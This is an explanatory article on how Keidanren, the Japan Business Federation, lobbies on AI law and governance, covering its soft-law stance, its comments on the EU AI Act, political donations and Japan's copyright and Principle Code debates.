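# Keidanren and Japanese business lobbying on AI law and governance

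## What is Keidanren, and how does it try to influence policy?

Keidanren (経団連), the Japan Business Federation, is Japan's largest business lobby. Most of its members are large companies and industry associations, and it takes positions on almost every area of government policy, from tax and wages to nuclear power and immigration. Since 2019 it has argued that Japan should govern artificial intelligence mainly through guidelines, voluntary efforts by companies and existing laws.

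That position rests on a distinction between soft law and hard law. Soft law means guidelines, codes and standards that state expected conduct but carry no legal penalty, such as the AI Guidelines for Business, which two ministries issued in April 2024. Hard law means binding statutes and regulations that the state can enforce. One example is the Political Funds Control Act, which applies to Keidanren's members. Under the Act, a company may make political donations only to parties and their designated fund bodies, up to a yearly ceiling that depends on the company's capital.

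### Members and leaders

Business leaders founded Keidanren in August 1946, a year after Japan's surrender, to help rebuild the economy. A separate employers' federation, Nikkeiren, followed in 1948 and dealt with wages and unions. The two merged in 2002. Keidanren's *ANNUAL REPORT 2026* attributes the merger to the growing importance of social security, employment and education in running a company. On 1 April 2026, Keidanren had 1,763 members: 1,580 companies, 150 associations and 33 special members. Its secretariat employed 229 people, and its ordinary income in fiscal 2025 was 7.67 billion yen.

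Most of Keidanren's 19 vice-chairs who come from companies are from manufacturing or finance. Seven are from manufacturers, including Toyota, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, Sony and Fujitsu, and five are from banks, insurers or securities firms. Trading houses, shipping, rail and the telecoms group NTT fill most of the other places. A few of these companies sell AI systems, and nearly all buy them. No internet company or large American AI developer has a vice-chair, though the chair of DeNA, a games and internet firm, is in the second tier of leadership as a vice-chair of the Board of Councillors.

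### From working group to minister

A proposal on AI or data usually starts in a working group or task force, where specialists from member companies compare their needs and the rules that hinder them. The secretariat organises the meetings, collects members' comments and does much of the drafting. The draft then goes to the Committee on Digital Economy, one of eight committees that Keidanren groups under innovation, and from there to the federation's leadership. Once the leaders approve it, it becomes the opinion of Keidanren as a whole and the secretariat publishes it. Keidanren released four texts on 16 September 2025 and four more on 16 December, on subjects as different as corporate governance and foreign workers. The texts may come out in batches because a regular leadership meeting approves them together.

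Keidanren may hand a proposal to a minister weeks or months after publishing it, usually with a photographer present. It published its tourism proposal on 14 October 2025 and gave it to the transport minister on 25 November. Keidanren also compiles a yearly list of regulatory requests from member companies, which report the rules that hamper them. It published the 2025 list in September and gave it to the responsible minister, Kiuchi Minoru, on 19 December.

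Because so many companies must approve a Keidanren text, it tends towards positions that none of them will oppose. This probably helps to explain why Keidanren prefers soft law on AI. Sellers such as Fujitsu and buyers such as banks can easily agree that they want few binding duties, but they would find it harder to agree on which of them should pay when a system fails.

The secretariat's bureaus give the committees continuity. In its committee plans for 2025, 経団連 names the bureau responsible for each committee. The general affairs bureau, for example, is responsible for the Special Committee on Politics, which holds policy talks with leading politicians and evaluates the parties. The federation also has a think tank, the 21st Century Public Policy Institute, which changed its name to 経団連総合政策研究所 (2025) on 29 May 2025. University professors lead most of its projects, which in fiscal 2025 covered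 the United States, Europe, China, Korea, capitalism and democracy, economic security and international tax, with none about AI alone. The institute supplies research and academic contacts, while the committees and bureaus produce the federation's demands.

### Society 5.0 and three chairs

Much of Keidanren's writing on AI uses the phrase "Society 5.0", which the government introduced in the Fifth Science and Technology Basic Plan, adopted by the cabinet in January 2016. The phrase describes a society that uses data and AI to solve social problems and to grow, following the hunting, farming, industrial and information societies. Keidanren took up the phrase within months and published its own vision of Society 5.0 in November 2018. Because the government used the phrase first, its appearance in a government document is not evidence of Keidanren's influence.

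In November 2017 the federation also rewrote its Charter of Corporate Behavior, the code of conduct it urges members to follow, with the new aim of achieving the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) through Society 5.0. The Charter is a form of private soft law, which Keidanren can press members to follow but cannot enforce with fines. Keidanren's *2025 ANNUAL REPORT* (2025) describes a later amendment to Principle 2 on support for suppliers, which Keidanren credits with leading more companies to sign a declaration on fair dealing.

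Keidanren's last three chairs have had different priorities on digital policy. Nakanishi Hiroaki of Hitachi (2018–21) centred his growth strategy on Society 5.0. Under him, Keidanren (2019) listed digital government, free flows of data across borders and wider use of AI among its policy issues for the year. Tokura Masakazu of Sumitomo Chemical (2021–25) pushed for companies to share data, and in October 2024 the federation proposed "industrial data spaces", common frameworks through which firms can link their data. Tsutsui Yoshinobu (筒井義信) of Nippon Life, chair since May 2025, puts investment first. In *重要政策課題*, a paper for the government's growth strategy council, 筒井 (2025) asked for more domestic investment in AI, chips and robots, "bold" tax measures to support it, and links between public and private data.

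### Proposals, comments and seats

Written proposals are Keidanren's most visible way of influencing policy, and it can deliver them directly to the prime minister. It gave Prime Minister Takaichi Sanae one on Asian energy policy at her office on 12 November 2026, according to *経団連、「AZEC2.0」提言を高市首相に手交 既設石炭火力の継続へ欧州への働きかけ求める* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. Keidanren also submits public comments, which get less attention. Before issuing a regulation, a ministry must normally publish the draft and take comments for at least 30 days, and Keidanren's committees use these periods to object to particular clauses.

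A seat on a government panel lets Keidanren give its views earlier, while officials are still deciding what to draft. Okuda Hiroshi of Toyota, the first chair after the merger, joined the Council on Economic and Fiscal Policy, where ministers and private members discuss the government's main economic plan. Most of his successors have also held seats on major government councils. Two days after his paper for the growth strategy council, 筒井 (2025) used *今後の経済財政運営の課題* to give the Council on Economic and Fiscal Policy his views on the coming budget, including multi-year public spending in strategic fields. Keidanren also had a seat on the AI System Study Group, which worked out the basis of Japan's AI law.

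This kind of access also lets the government make requests of business. Takaichi spoke at Keidanren's 80th anniversary party in October 2026 and remarked that many cabinet ministers had come too. The transcript, 首相官邸's *日本経済団体連合会創立８０周年記念パーティ* (2026), is mostly about the economy and her government's plans for it, but near the end she asked her hosts to invest boldly and raise wages.

### Party evaluations and political donations

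Every autumn Keidanren evaluates the main parties' policies and, on the same day, calls on its members to make political donations. For the governing parties, it draws up a table listing its demands alongside the government's record. On 13 October 2026 it rated the coalition led by the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) "highly". 春夏冬 (2026), in *経団連「主要政党の政策評価2026」 与党欄は自民と維新、公明は野党欄に移る*, compared this evaluation with the 2025 edition and found that Komeito had moved to the opposition column and Nippon Ishin to the government column, following the change of coalition, while the wording of the donation call had not changed. Without naming a party, Keidanren asks members to give, at their own discretion, to parties whose policies promote healthy business growth in a free economy and better living standards.

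Keidanren has stopped and restarted the practice as the LDP's fortunes have changed. Tansa's investigative history *249 companies each donated over 100 million yen* (2025) begins with the decades when Keidanren mediated the allocation of donations among its members. Keidanren decided to give up that role in 1974, amid public anger over election money, and again in 1993 after further scandals. In 2004, under Okuda, it began to grade the parties from A to E. The LDP received one A, eight Bs and a C, while the opposition Democratic Party received nothing above a B. A Keidanren leader at the time described the method as a cycle of "plan, do, see, and support". The federation dropped both the grades and its call for donations in 2010, when the Democrats were in power, and resumed the call in 2014, when Abe Shinzo was prime minister.

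In 2025, the latest year with accounts, companies and other organisations gave 2.31 billion yen to the LDP's fund body, the National Political Association, 2.3% less than in 2024, according to 日本時事新聞's *国民政治協会、2025年の企業・団体献金は23億円 自民党本部へ13回で計23億円* (2026). The total includes donors outside Keidanren but excludes money that companies give directly to local party branches. The fund body passed 2.3 billion yen to LDP headquarters, or 10.8% of the headquarters' income. State subsidies supplied 61.7%, according to しんぶん赤旗's *２０２５年政治資金収支報告/増える企業献金 強まる税金依存* (2026). Corporate gifts to the fund body fell, although the headline of that article, from the Communist Party's newspaper, refers to rising corporate donations. Gifts to the fund body from political associations, many of which represent particular industries, rose by a third to 437 million yen.

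Shiokawa Tetsuya of the Communist Party argued that companies have no vote, so they infringe voters' rights when they use large sums to sway policy, Japan Press (2024) reported. Tansa's reporters claim that big companies pay and policy then follows their wishes. Their database of donations over 46 years ranks the banking group MUFG first with 7.3 billion yen, followed by Mizuho, Toyota and Sumitomo Mitsui. Executives of all four are vice-chairs of Keidanren in 2026. This overlap shows that the federation's leaders and the party's main funders are largely the same companies, but it does not link any payment to a decision on AI or any other issue.

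Keidanren defends political donations by arguing that democracy costs money and that taxpayers should not be the only ones to pay for it. In Keidanren's *Chairman Tokura's Statements and Comments at His Press Conference* (2024), Tokura said that parties should rely first on members' fees and their own business income, supplemented by voluntary private donations, and that it would be unsound to depend on public subsidies alone. He also called for clean money and full transparency. In its 2026 statement, the federation adds that donations made in response to its call go through the parties' fund bodies and are not meant to win particular favours. It cites a 1970 Supreme Court ruling on a donation by Yawata Steel, in which the court treated support for political parties as something society can expect of a company.

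The ruling is weaker support for corporate donations than Keidanren suggests. The court held that companies may donate but left parliament free to impose significant limits, according to a column from Chuo University (2025). A ban would probably achieve little, according to the same column, since companies could buy advertisements in party journals instead. In November 2026, Komeito and the Constitutional Democrats submitted a bill that would cap a company's yearly gifts to any one fund body at a fifth of its total allowance. Jiji Press' *Paths to Tighter Political Donations Rules in Japan Remain Unclear* had described the ruling and opposition parties as far apart that August, so the bill's prospects looked poor.

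Keidanren denies that it seeks favours, but it sends members its call for donations on the same day as a table showing how far the government has met the federation's demands.

### The Digital Agency: request and result

Japan's Digital Agency is a good test of claims about Keidanren's influence because it lies outside AI law and the dates are clear. In May 2020 Keidanren published a proposal on digital transformation, meaning the rebuilding of companies, industries and public administration around data. That September it issued an emergency proposal for a Digital Agency to act as a command post across the ministries. The agency opened on 1 September 2021. The prime minister heads it, it can issue recommendations to other ministries, and about 200 of its first 600 or so staff came from the private sector.

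Suga Yoshihide promised a digital agency in early September 2020, while he was running for the LDP leadership. Keidanren's emergency proposal came out after he had taken office, so it cannot have caused the promise, although the request and the result look much alike. The proposal may have affected the agency's design, which officials worked out over the following months.

The May proposal came before the promise, but so did the pandemic. That spring the government offered every resident 100,000 yen, and local offices ended up checking the online applications by hand. Politicians had little need of lobbying to see that the state's computer systems had failed.

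Keidanren's influence is also hard to measure because other groups claim credit for the same policies. The Japan Association of New Economy (新経連), a younger lobby with roots in the internet industry, keeps a table that pairs its requests with government decisions. Its *2024年以降の政策提言実績* (2026) lists its request of 10 September 2025 for a tax measure to spur bold domestic investment beside the tax break that the government announced on 26 December. Tsutsui had asked for much the same thing in November, and Keidanren's 2026 evaluation credits Nippon Ishin with helping to bring the tax break about. All three organisations may have contributed, as may the finance and industry ministries, but matching a request to an outcome cannot show how much any of them mattered.

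Keidanren often cites matches between its proposals and government policy when it describes its own record. It reports, for instance, that the government's current science and technology plan included much of what it proposed in April 2025. Better evidence of influence would be a draft that changed after Keidanren objected to it, minutes in which officials discuss its request, or a measure that nobody else was asking for. Its work on data spaces comes closer to that standard. Keidanren published a second proposal on the subject in May 2025, and in June it and the Digital Agency set up a public-private council on data sharing. Keidanren's role in creating the council is on record, although helping to found it does not guarantee that the council will adopt Keidanren's views.

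## What rules for AI has Keidanren asked for?

Keidanren published its first full position on AI, the *AI Utilization Strategy*, on 19 February 2019. Japan had no AI law then, and a government council was finishing a set of ethical principles. Most of the strategy is advice on how to use the technology. Its five principles are to use AI to achieve Society 5.0 and the SDGs, use it for diversity and inclusion, make institutions and companies "AI-ready" (prepared to use AI), develop "trusted quality AI", and promote a proper understanding of AI.

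Keidanren also set out guidelines for companies, individuals and institutions. It said individuals need training, from top researchers to ordinary users, and institutions should open up public data, make it easier to share data and trained models, and consider privacy, security and human rights from the design stage. Keidanren preferred to let the parties settle liability by contract, backed by insurance and accident investigations. This approach works between a software supplier and a bank but does less for a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car, who has no contract with anyone involved.

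Keidanren drew up a table that ranks companies on five levels by their skill at using AI. A company at level 1 discusses AI methods without using any, and may need years to extract data from its old systems. At level 2 it tries AI on a few simple tasks, with outside help. By level 3 it can see how to automate its existing workflows and has begun to use AI strategically. At level 4 AI drives the value of its core business, and at level 5 the company is "AI-powered" and is remaking its whole industry. Ethics has a small place in the table, where a level 2 company still has data and ethics problems that more advanced companies have resolved. But a company could reach level 5 without any outsider checking its systems.

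### The "AI-Ready Society"

Five weeks later the government adopted its *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*, which also call for an "AI-Ready Society". In Digital Watch's English text, the phrase means "a society adapted to the use of AI".

The overlap reflects how the council was set up. Its founding rules of April 2018 required it to draw on three Japanese documents, including Keidanren's AI principles, which were still unfinished. Kitano Hiroaki, president of Sony Computer Science Laboratories, led the Keidanren task force writing them and was also the council's vice-chair. Eleven of the council's 25 members came from companies, including Toyota, Hitachi, NEC and NTT Data. Most of the others were academics or public researchers, and no trade union had a seat.

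The government published its draft, with a section on the "AI-Ready Society", at the end of 2018, some weeks before Keidanren's strategy came out. But Keidanren had brought the phrase to the council long before that, at the first meeting. Keidanren's slides, 経団連's *Society 5.0実現に向けたAI活用原則の策定について* (2018), presented an "AI-Ready Society" and "AI-Ready Company" as conditions for Society 5.0. According to the minutes, 内閣府's *第1回 人間中心のＡＩ社会原則検討会議議事録* (2018), Ataka Kazuto of Yahoo Japan then suggested that Japan propose an "AI-Ready planet" to the world, an idea he said he was working on with Kitano in Keidanren's task force.

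The slogan matters less than the substance of the final text, 統合イノベーション戦略推進会議's *人間中心の AI 社会原則* (2019), which suited business in several ways. It envisages governance through companies' voluntary efforts as well as through law, calls for principles for developers to be non-binding, and commits the government to reforming regulations that hinder AI. It also goes further on rights than Keidanren's strategy does, stating that AI must not infringe constitutional rights and that people must receive explanations suited to the use and the situation. The demand for explanations stayed in even though Fujitsu and the software lobby BSA had objected that it was too prescriptive.

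Kitano did not always side with companies that wanted softer wording. Minutes of a meeting he chaired on 28 February 2019 show that officials proposed toning down a warning that AI cannot always cope with rare events or deliberate attacks. The statistician Higuchi Tomoyuki objected that this weakened an important message. Kitano agreed, and the final text still says it is impossible for AI to respond properly every time.

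### What Keidanren told Brussels

The Japanese principles carried no penalties, but the European Commission was preparing a law that would. Keidanren first replied in June 2020 with its *Comments on "White Paper on Artificial Intelligence"*. Keidanren argued that AI is only a tool, so risk comes from how people use it, and that it was too early to define or regulate "high-risk AI". It wanted the EU to write guidelines instead. It also complained that the Commission's definition of AI covered a broad range of ordinary information systems.

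Yet the Japanese council, whose vice-chair led Keidanren's task force, had chosen an equally broad definition a year earlier. Its principles cover "highly complex information systems in general", and it kept that scope although many commenters found it too wide. A broad definition puts little burden on companies when the text is voluntary, but in the EU it would determine who had to pay for compliance.

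In September 2020, when the Commission set out its options, Keidanren backed soft law, with a joint scheme for government and industry to assess companies' voluntary steps. Keidanren's *Comments on Inception Impact Assessment* (2020) rejects a law covering every use of AI, arguing that systems for tuning a factory or saving energy do not threaten anyone's rights and that such a law would only make them more expensive. Keidanren welcomed the idea of a single harmonised framework, however, because uncertainty over compliance had already undermined many business negotiations.

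By 2021 the Commission had published a draft law, and Keidanren then tried to narrow it. Keidanren's *Opinions on the Proposed European Artificial Intelligence Act* goes through the draft article by article. The table compares its main requests, and the 2020 complaint about the definition, with the Act that the EU adopted in 2024.

| Point | What Keidanren wanted | What the final Act does |
|---|---|---|
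| Definition of AI | A narrower one | Drops the draft's list of techniques and covers systems that infer how to produce outputs, which leaves out simple rule-based software |
| High-risk scope | Fewer systems, judged use by use | Keeps a list of high-risk fields but exempts some systems in them, such as those doing a narrow procedural task |
| Subliminal techniques | A ban on deliberate use only | Bans techniques whose aim or effect is to distort behaviour in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm |
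| Training data | Realistic, verifiable duties in place of "free of errors and complete", and no geographic requirements | Requires error-free and complete data "to the best extent possible", and keeps the geographic requirement |
| Human oversight | A waiver or lighter duty where AI is more accurate than people or free of bias | Offers no such waiver, but scales oversight to the risk |
| Source code | No access for authorities | Allows access only when it is necessary and other checks have proved insufficient |
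| Fines | Limits on their size, with account taken of intent and gain | Raises the top rate from 6% to 7% of world turnover, sets 3% for most other breaches, and counts intent and gain |

Keidanren got part of what it wanted on the definition of AI, the high-risk list, data quality and source code, but lost on the top fine and human oversight. It cannot take much credit for the gains, since the Commission received 304 responses to its draft, according to JD Supra. JBCE, a lobby for Japanese companies in Europe, also asked for a clear definition of AI and a clear split of duties between providers and users.

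The biggest change between the draft and the final Act was the addition of a chapter on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, with extra duties for the most powerful. Keidanren had not discussed this change. Its premise that risk comes only from use offers little help with such models, because one model can have thousands of uses and its developer cannot foresee them all.

### The case against standing apart

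Some Japanese lawyers thought that relying on soft law would be bad for business. Ohya Takehiro, a legal philosopher at Keio University, made this argument to the government's council in May 2018, at the meeting where Kitano presented Keidanren's plans. He warned that if an unregulated technology suddenly causes harm, voters will demand harsh rules at once, and industry will then struggle for years to loosen them. He pointed to Japan's rules on drones. He proposed passing legislation early and keeping it modest enough not to deter companies.

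In February 2023, Sanbe Hiroyuki, a lawyer at Atsumi & Sakai, presented *EU・米国・中国におけるAI規制の動きとIT企業に求められる対応* (三部, 2023) to a study group of 新経連, the younger business lobby. He noted that some people in Japan urged the EU to adopt soft law but did not urge the United States to do the same. The EU, the United States and Canada were all drafting AI laws, he argued, and Japan had to decide whether to join them. Similar rules would make it easier for Japanese firms to export and for foreigners to invest in Japan. He also argued that relying on soft law alone was impossible, because existing statutes already apply to AI and someone has to work out how.

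三部's best example concerns a Japanese company that supplied face recognition to the British police. A court found the police's use of it unlawful, and the business failed. He suggested that if the EU's rules had existed when the company was developing the system, it would have known to look for other customers.

The part of his case that rests on the democracies acting together is now weaker. He expected Congress to pass a bipartisan privacy bill that would also have covered AI, but it did not become law. His point about liability and Ohya's about sudden backlash hold up better, since neither depends on what the United States does. Keidanren answers that early rules will be badly aimed because the technology keeps changing. That is a fair objection to detailed technical requirements, but it has less force against a law that settles who pays when something goes wrong.

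### After ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the following June Keidanren had a paper on generative AI. *Using AI to Realize Society 5.0 for SDGs* (Keidanren, 2023) called for "guardrails" to steer the use of AI. *AI事業者ガイドライン(第1.0版)について* (飯野, 2024), a set of slides by an economy ministry official, traces the government's own call for guardrails to a summary of AI issues by its AI Strategy Council in May 2023. Keidanren cited that summary in a footnote, so here it was following the government.

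In its 2023 paper, Keidanren also asked that developers and service providers not have to make all the effort. It wanted responsibility shared across the "AI ecosystem", with users improving their own understanding of AI. Keidanren had made the same request in Brussels in 2020 and 2021, when it wanted users to be responsible for misuse that a provider had warned them about. The paper does not specify how sellers and buyers of AI should divide that responsibility.

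Keidanren made its clearest concession to regulation in *AI Utilization Strategy II* (October 2023), which says that uses of AI that affect human life, human rights or society at a fundamental level need "appropriate" regulation. Keidanren added that other uses should not face excessive restriction and that the government should avoid excessive demands on developers and service providers. This was a change from three years earlier, when Keidanren had called it premature even to define high-risk AI. The concession was limited, however. Keidanren did not list the uses it had in mind or say who would enforce the rules, and in the next paragraph it asked the government to look beyond legal regulation to norms, markets and soft law.

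The paper also rejects any halt to AI development or use. Keidanren argued that advances in AI, like those in other digital technology, are irreversible, and that stopping is therefore "not a realistic option". It said Japan should become a leading user early, which would also give the country a voice in international rules. This is a reasonable answer to people who want to give up AI altogether, but regulators rarely face that choice. They can require a developer to test a model before release, or delay one system while others stay on sale, without a general halt. If advances in AI cannot be undone, that is a reason to check systems more carefully before release.

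Keidanren discussed the risks of copyright infringement, biased data, market dominance, forced transfer of technology to foreign governments, and a decline in people's ability to think for themselves. It did not mention the risk that models could help someone build a biological weapon or attack computer networks, or that people could lose control of a very capable system. It also did not ask for safety tests, incident reports or outside audits.

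This silence has precedents in the 2018 council. At its first meeting, the representative of Preferred Networks, a Japanese AI company, argued that debates about human-like general AI could not be precise enough to be useful. Ataka wanted to focus on preventing misuse rather than runaway machines, and proposed a ban in principle on AI weapons. The English outline of Keidanren's 2019 strategy does not include that ban. Leaving out speculative dangers made some sense in 2018, but by October 2023 the G7 governments were negotiating over them.

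Keidanren did want firm limits on two subjects, and both would mainly bind others. It asked that dominant AI and platform companies be stopped from abusing their bargaining power, and it opposed "unjust" demands by foreign governments for Japanese data, algorithms and models. It also wanted Japan to have a say in how openly foreign AI and platforms operate and publish their specifications. These positions fit the interests of companies that buy from American platforms and sell abroad, though it will be hard to ask foreign firms for openness while refusing it to foreign regulators.

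### Through the G7 and the OECD

Keidanren also works through the B7 and B20, international business groups that advise the G7 and G20, and through Business at OECD, which represents companies at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). In 2018, officials told the council that the B7 wanted governments to engage with business and gather solid evidence before regulating AI. The council was meant to supply Japan's contribution to the G7 and OECD, and two of its members, including its chair, Sudo Osamu, sat on the OECD expert group preparing AI principles. Ideas from Keidanren's task force could therefore reach the OECD fairly directly, although the OECD principles of May 2019 had many other sources.

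Some respondents to the government's 2018 draft asked for free transfer of data across borders, and officials added wording to that effect. Nakagawa Hiroshi of the research institute Riken pointed out that Japan's own privacy law does not allow personal data to move freely to countries with weaker protection. The final principles refer instead to the effective use of data across borders, on condition that privacy and security are assured. By then Prime Minister Abe had launched a similar formula, "data free flow with trust", which the G20 took up in Osaka in June 2019.

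Keidanren hosted the B7 in Tokyo in April 2023, a month before the G7 leaders met in Hiroshima. The leaders backed a new international arrangement to put "data free flow with trust" into practice and started the Hiroshima AI Process. The results of that process match several of Keidanren's requests. The principles and code of conduct of October 2023 are voluntary, and in December the G7 extended the principles from developers to everyone involved with AI, which resembles Keidanren's idea of shared responsibility. The G7 also aimed to make national rules compatible, as Keidanren wanted.

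The timing suggests that the G7's AI code of conduct was not a lobbying success for Keidanren. G7 ministers had agreed on an action plan for compatible AI tools in April 2023, and in September they decided to work towards the code. Keidanren cited both decisions in its October strategy and asked governments to build on them. The code also goes well beyond what Keidanren had requested of developers, calling on them to test advanced systems for dangers such as help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and to report incidents. Keidanren could accept a demanding code partly because it carries no fines.

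### Loosening old rules

Japan chose guidelines and then, in May 2025, an AI Promotion Act that relies on cooperation, so Keidanren had few new duties to resist and turned its attention to growth and older laws. FUTURE DESIGN 2040, its long-term vision published in December 2024, describes a Japan built on science and technology and on trade and investment. Keidanren published its yearly list of regulatory requests in September 2025.

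Article 72 of the Attorney Act is an example of the rules at stake. It bars anyone but lawyers from handling legal disputes for pay, which affects AI legal services, the subject of a hearing in January 2026. Legislators wrote it with human amateurs and fixers in mind, but software that reviews contracts now has to comply with it too. The Justice Ministry issued guidance in August 2023 on which services are legally safe, but the guidance does not bind the courts, so a company that goes further still runs a risk. Soft law here leaves businesses with the same uncertainty that Keidanren had complained about in Brussels.

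The government has accepted the general idea. On 19 December 2025, the day Keidanren handed over its list, Prime Minister Takaichi told her AI minister to expand the AI Basic Plan by the summer of 2026, with institutional reform as one of the themes. The shared date is probably a coincidence, and the government had already promised in 2019 to remove rules that hinder AI. A working group on institutional reform met four times in February and March 2026, according to a Cabinet Office discussion paper from April. The ruling party is thinking along similar lines. 自由民主党's *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026), from May, has a section on moving from "the strength of regulation" to "the design of trust".

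Keidanren has meanwhile become more cautious about some uses of AI. In April 2026 it issued advice on using AI in personnel work, such as hiring and promotion. 経団連 (2026) starts from the premise that AI supports human decisions in this work, and asks companies to ensure safety, fairness and transparency. In 2020 and 2021, by contrast, Keidanren had urged the EU to waive human oversight where a system proved more accurate than people. Hiring is on the EU's high-risk list, and it is plausibly one of the uses affecting human rights that Keidanren said in 2023 should be regulated. For its own members, however, Keidanren chose to offer guidance and examples from eight companies.

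## What does Keidanren want on copyright, personal data and domestic AI?

Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act is one old rule that Keidanren has not asked the government to loosen, because it already gives AI developers a lot of freedom. It lets anyone use a copyrighted work without permission or payment if the purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or feelings the work expresses. Data analysis and training a commercial AI model both qualify. Keidanren also noted in its June 2023 paper on generative AI that a developer still needs permission if the use would "unreasonably prejudice" the copyright owner's interests.

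### How Article 30-4 works

Suppose a developer copies ten million pictures from the web to train an image model, including pages that a manga artist posted on her own site. Article 30-4 allows this without her permission or any payment to her, because the developer is copying the pages to extract statistical patterns, not to enjoy the manga. But if the developer then trains the model further on her work alone so that it will reproduce her drawings, part of the purpose is to let people enjoy her expression, and the developer needs her permission.

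The exception for unreasonable harm is narrow. The standard example is a database sold for data analysis. If the artist's publisher licensed a collection of manga pages for AI training, a developer who copied it without paying would fall under the exception by undercutting the market for it. Under guidance that the Agency for Cultural Affairs issued in March 2024, the exception may also apply to a developer who evades a website's block on crawlers (programs that collect web pages) when the owner plans to sell such a database. But the artist cannot rely on the exception merely because the model draws in her style and she loses commissions, since copyright does not protect style.

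Courts judge the model's output separately, so lawful training can still lead to an unlawful picture. If a user generates a picture like one of the artist's, she must show similarity, meaning that people can recognise her creative expression in it, and dependence, meaning that it derives from her picture and does not resemble it by chance. Under the 2024 guidance, a court would normally presume dependence if her picture was in the training data, even if the user had never seen it. Her case may therefore depend on what the developer copied, which she usually cannot find out.

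### A federation with members on both sides

Keidanren's members include sellers and buyers of AI that want this freedom, but also companies that could lose from it, such as Sony, which owns music, film and games businesses. Keidanren also has a Creative Economy Committee, which promotes the content industry. *Intellectual Property Planning Content Strategy Working Group* (Nakamura Ichiya, 2025) described a survey of the industry that Keidanren had commissioned. The survey put growth over the past 11 years at 2% for Japan, 6% for the United States, Britain and South Korea, and more than 20% for China, although about half of the world's 25 top-earning content franchises were Japanese.

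In *AI Utilization Strategy II*, published in October 2023, Keidanren asked for measures to help both AI companies and content companies. For AI companies, it asked the government to clarify Article 30-4 with more examples and to explain what counts as similarity and dependence. It also said that if the government let rights holders opt out of training, companies using their works should not face "excessive limitations or burdens". For content companies, it asked for a system that returns appropriate profits to rights holders based on how developers actually use their works. Keidanren warned that without such a system, others would exploit Japanese content freely and the country would lose income.

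In its strategy, Keidanren wanted users of AI to be free of the risk of infringement and did not want service providers to bear it alone. It did not say how much of the risk developers or artists should bear, who would pay rights holders, or how much. Paying them according to actual use would require records of which works went into a model, and AI companies have strongly opposed disclosing those.

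The request for clarity was the easiest to meet. The Agency for Cultural Affairs provided much of it in guidance five months later, but its copyright subcommittee had already taken up the subject in the summer of 2023, before Keidanren published its strategy. The guidance does not bind the courts, and it did not settle the argument with rights holders.

### What newspapers and creators want

Japan's newspaper association told a government panel on 21 April 2026 that it had been asking for protection for three years. According to the minutes (Cabinet Secretariat, *AI時代の知的財産権検討会（第11回）*, 2026), it said that its members' sites use robots.txt, a file that lists pages crawlers should not visit, but that some AI companies ignored it, hid their crawlers' names or got the articles through third parties. The association argued that companies have little reason to sign a licence if they can take articles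 for free. It wanted the government to press foreign companies in particular, and to legislate quickly if they did not improve.

CODA, a body that fights piracy of Japanese content abroad, had been negotiating with OpenAI over its video generator Sora 2. It compared the negotiations to a Little League team playing in the major leagues. CODA complained that foreign developers interpret Article 30-4 too broadly and overlook that it doesn't cover training partly meant to reproduce a work's expression. But CODA was less eager for legislation than the newspapers were, and in its slides it asked the government to make voluntary rules effective before turning to penalties.

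In comments to the government, many individual creators said they had closed social media accounts or deleted their posts to keep their work out of training data, giving up the places where they found an audience.

### The Principle Code

The government adopted the voluntary rules, called the Principle Code, on 25 August 2026. They cover Japanese and foreign companies that develop generative AI or offer it to the public in Japan. Under the final text, the Cabinet Office's *Principles-Code for Protection of Intellectual Property Protection and Transparency*, a company that accepts the code says so on its website, notifies the Cabinet Office, and either follows each principle or explains why it does not. The Cabinet Office publishes a list of these companies but does not check their statements.

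Principle 1 calls for companies to publish an outline of the model, the kinds of training data and the crawlers that gathered the data. They should also report whether they obey robots.txt, avoid pirate sites and keep training logs. Under Principle 2, someone who is suing or preparing to sue can ask whether the training data include a particular web address. Principle 3 gives a similar right to users worried that something they generated may infringe. The draft that went to the panel on 18 August requires these users to submit their prompt and promise not to use the answer in a lawsuit.

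The manga artist could use Principle 2 to ask whether the developer had crawled her site, but a footnote excludes questions about whether it had copied a particular drawing. If the developer had found her pages on a fan's blog instead, it could mislead her by truthfully saying it had not crawled her site. CODA and the newspapers had both asked for the principle to cover questions about the work itself, but the government refused.

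Software companies wanted Principles 2 and 3 deleted. The software lobby BSA told the panel that a trained model stores numerical parameters and keeps no copy of its training data, so nobody can trace an output back to one web address. Principle 2, however, concerns what the developer collected, which is a matter of its records. BSA's argument is a good reason only for not asking where a particular picture came from. Okada Atsushi, a lawyer on the panel, pressed BSA on whether it meant that answering was impossible or only difficult in some cases.

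Other objections were stronger. The Japan Association of New Economy (新経連), a younger business lobby than Keidanren, pointed out that many companies build services on someone else's model and cannot know what went into it. It also argued that courts already have procedures for ordering a party to hand over evidence, and that these protect secrets better than a signed promise can. ABEJA and ten other Japanese AI companies said that Principles 2 and 3 had no equivalent in the EU's AI Act.

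The government received 2,161 comments on its first draft between December 2025 and January 2026, and then changed the text considerably. The minutes of the August meeting, Cabinet Secretariat's *AI時代の知的財産権検討会（第13回）* (2026), show what business gained:

- The code no longer covers research that stays in the laboratory, contractors who build only part of a system, or a company's in-house system built on its own data.
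- It does not require companies to reveal trade secrets or security information.
- A company that shows it is technically unable to answer a request has given a sufficient explanation.

Business did not get everything it wanted. The government kept Principles 2 and 3, and officials told a panel member who spoke for start-ups that cost alone would not be a good enough excuse. The government also dropped an open-source software exemption that 新経連 had wanted to keep, after companies and rights holders questioned it.

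The link between lobbying and result is unusually clear here because a published draft changed in the direction that named groups had requested. Takenaka Toshiko, a panel member, said the revision had resolved the concerns of the electronics association JEITA and the intellectual property association JIPA. BSA welcomed the changes as partly reflecting its proposals. Okada Yosuke, head of ABEJA, said AI companies would find the new version easier to follow.

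Keidanren's role is much less clear. It was not among the groups at the hearing on 21 April, and the Cabinet Secretariat's *AI時代の知的財産権検討会（第12回）* (2026) does not list it for the second hearing two days later, where publishers, broadcasters, the record industry and JEITA appeared. The officials' summary of the comments does not name the senders, so it does not show whether Keidanren submitted any. Keidanren's members are divided, so it may have been content to leave the work to specialist groups. JIPA had the same difficulty. It told the panel that its secretariat, rather than the usual member company, was presenting its opinion because members with different interests had drafted it together.

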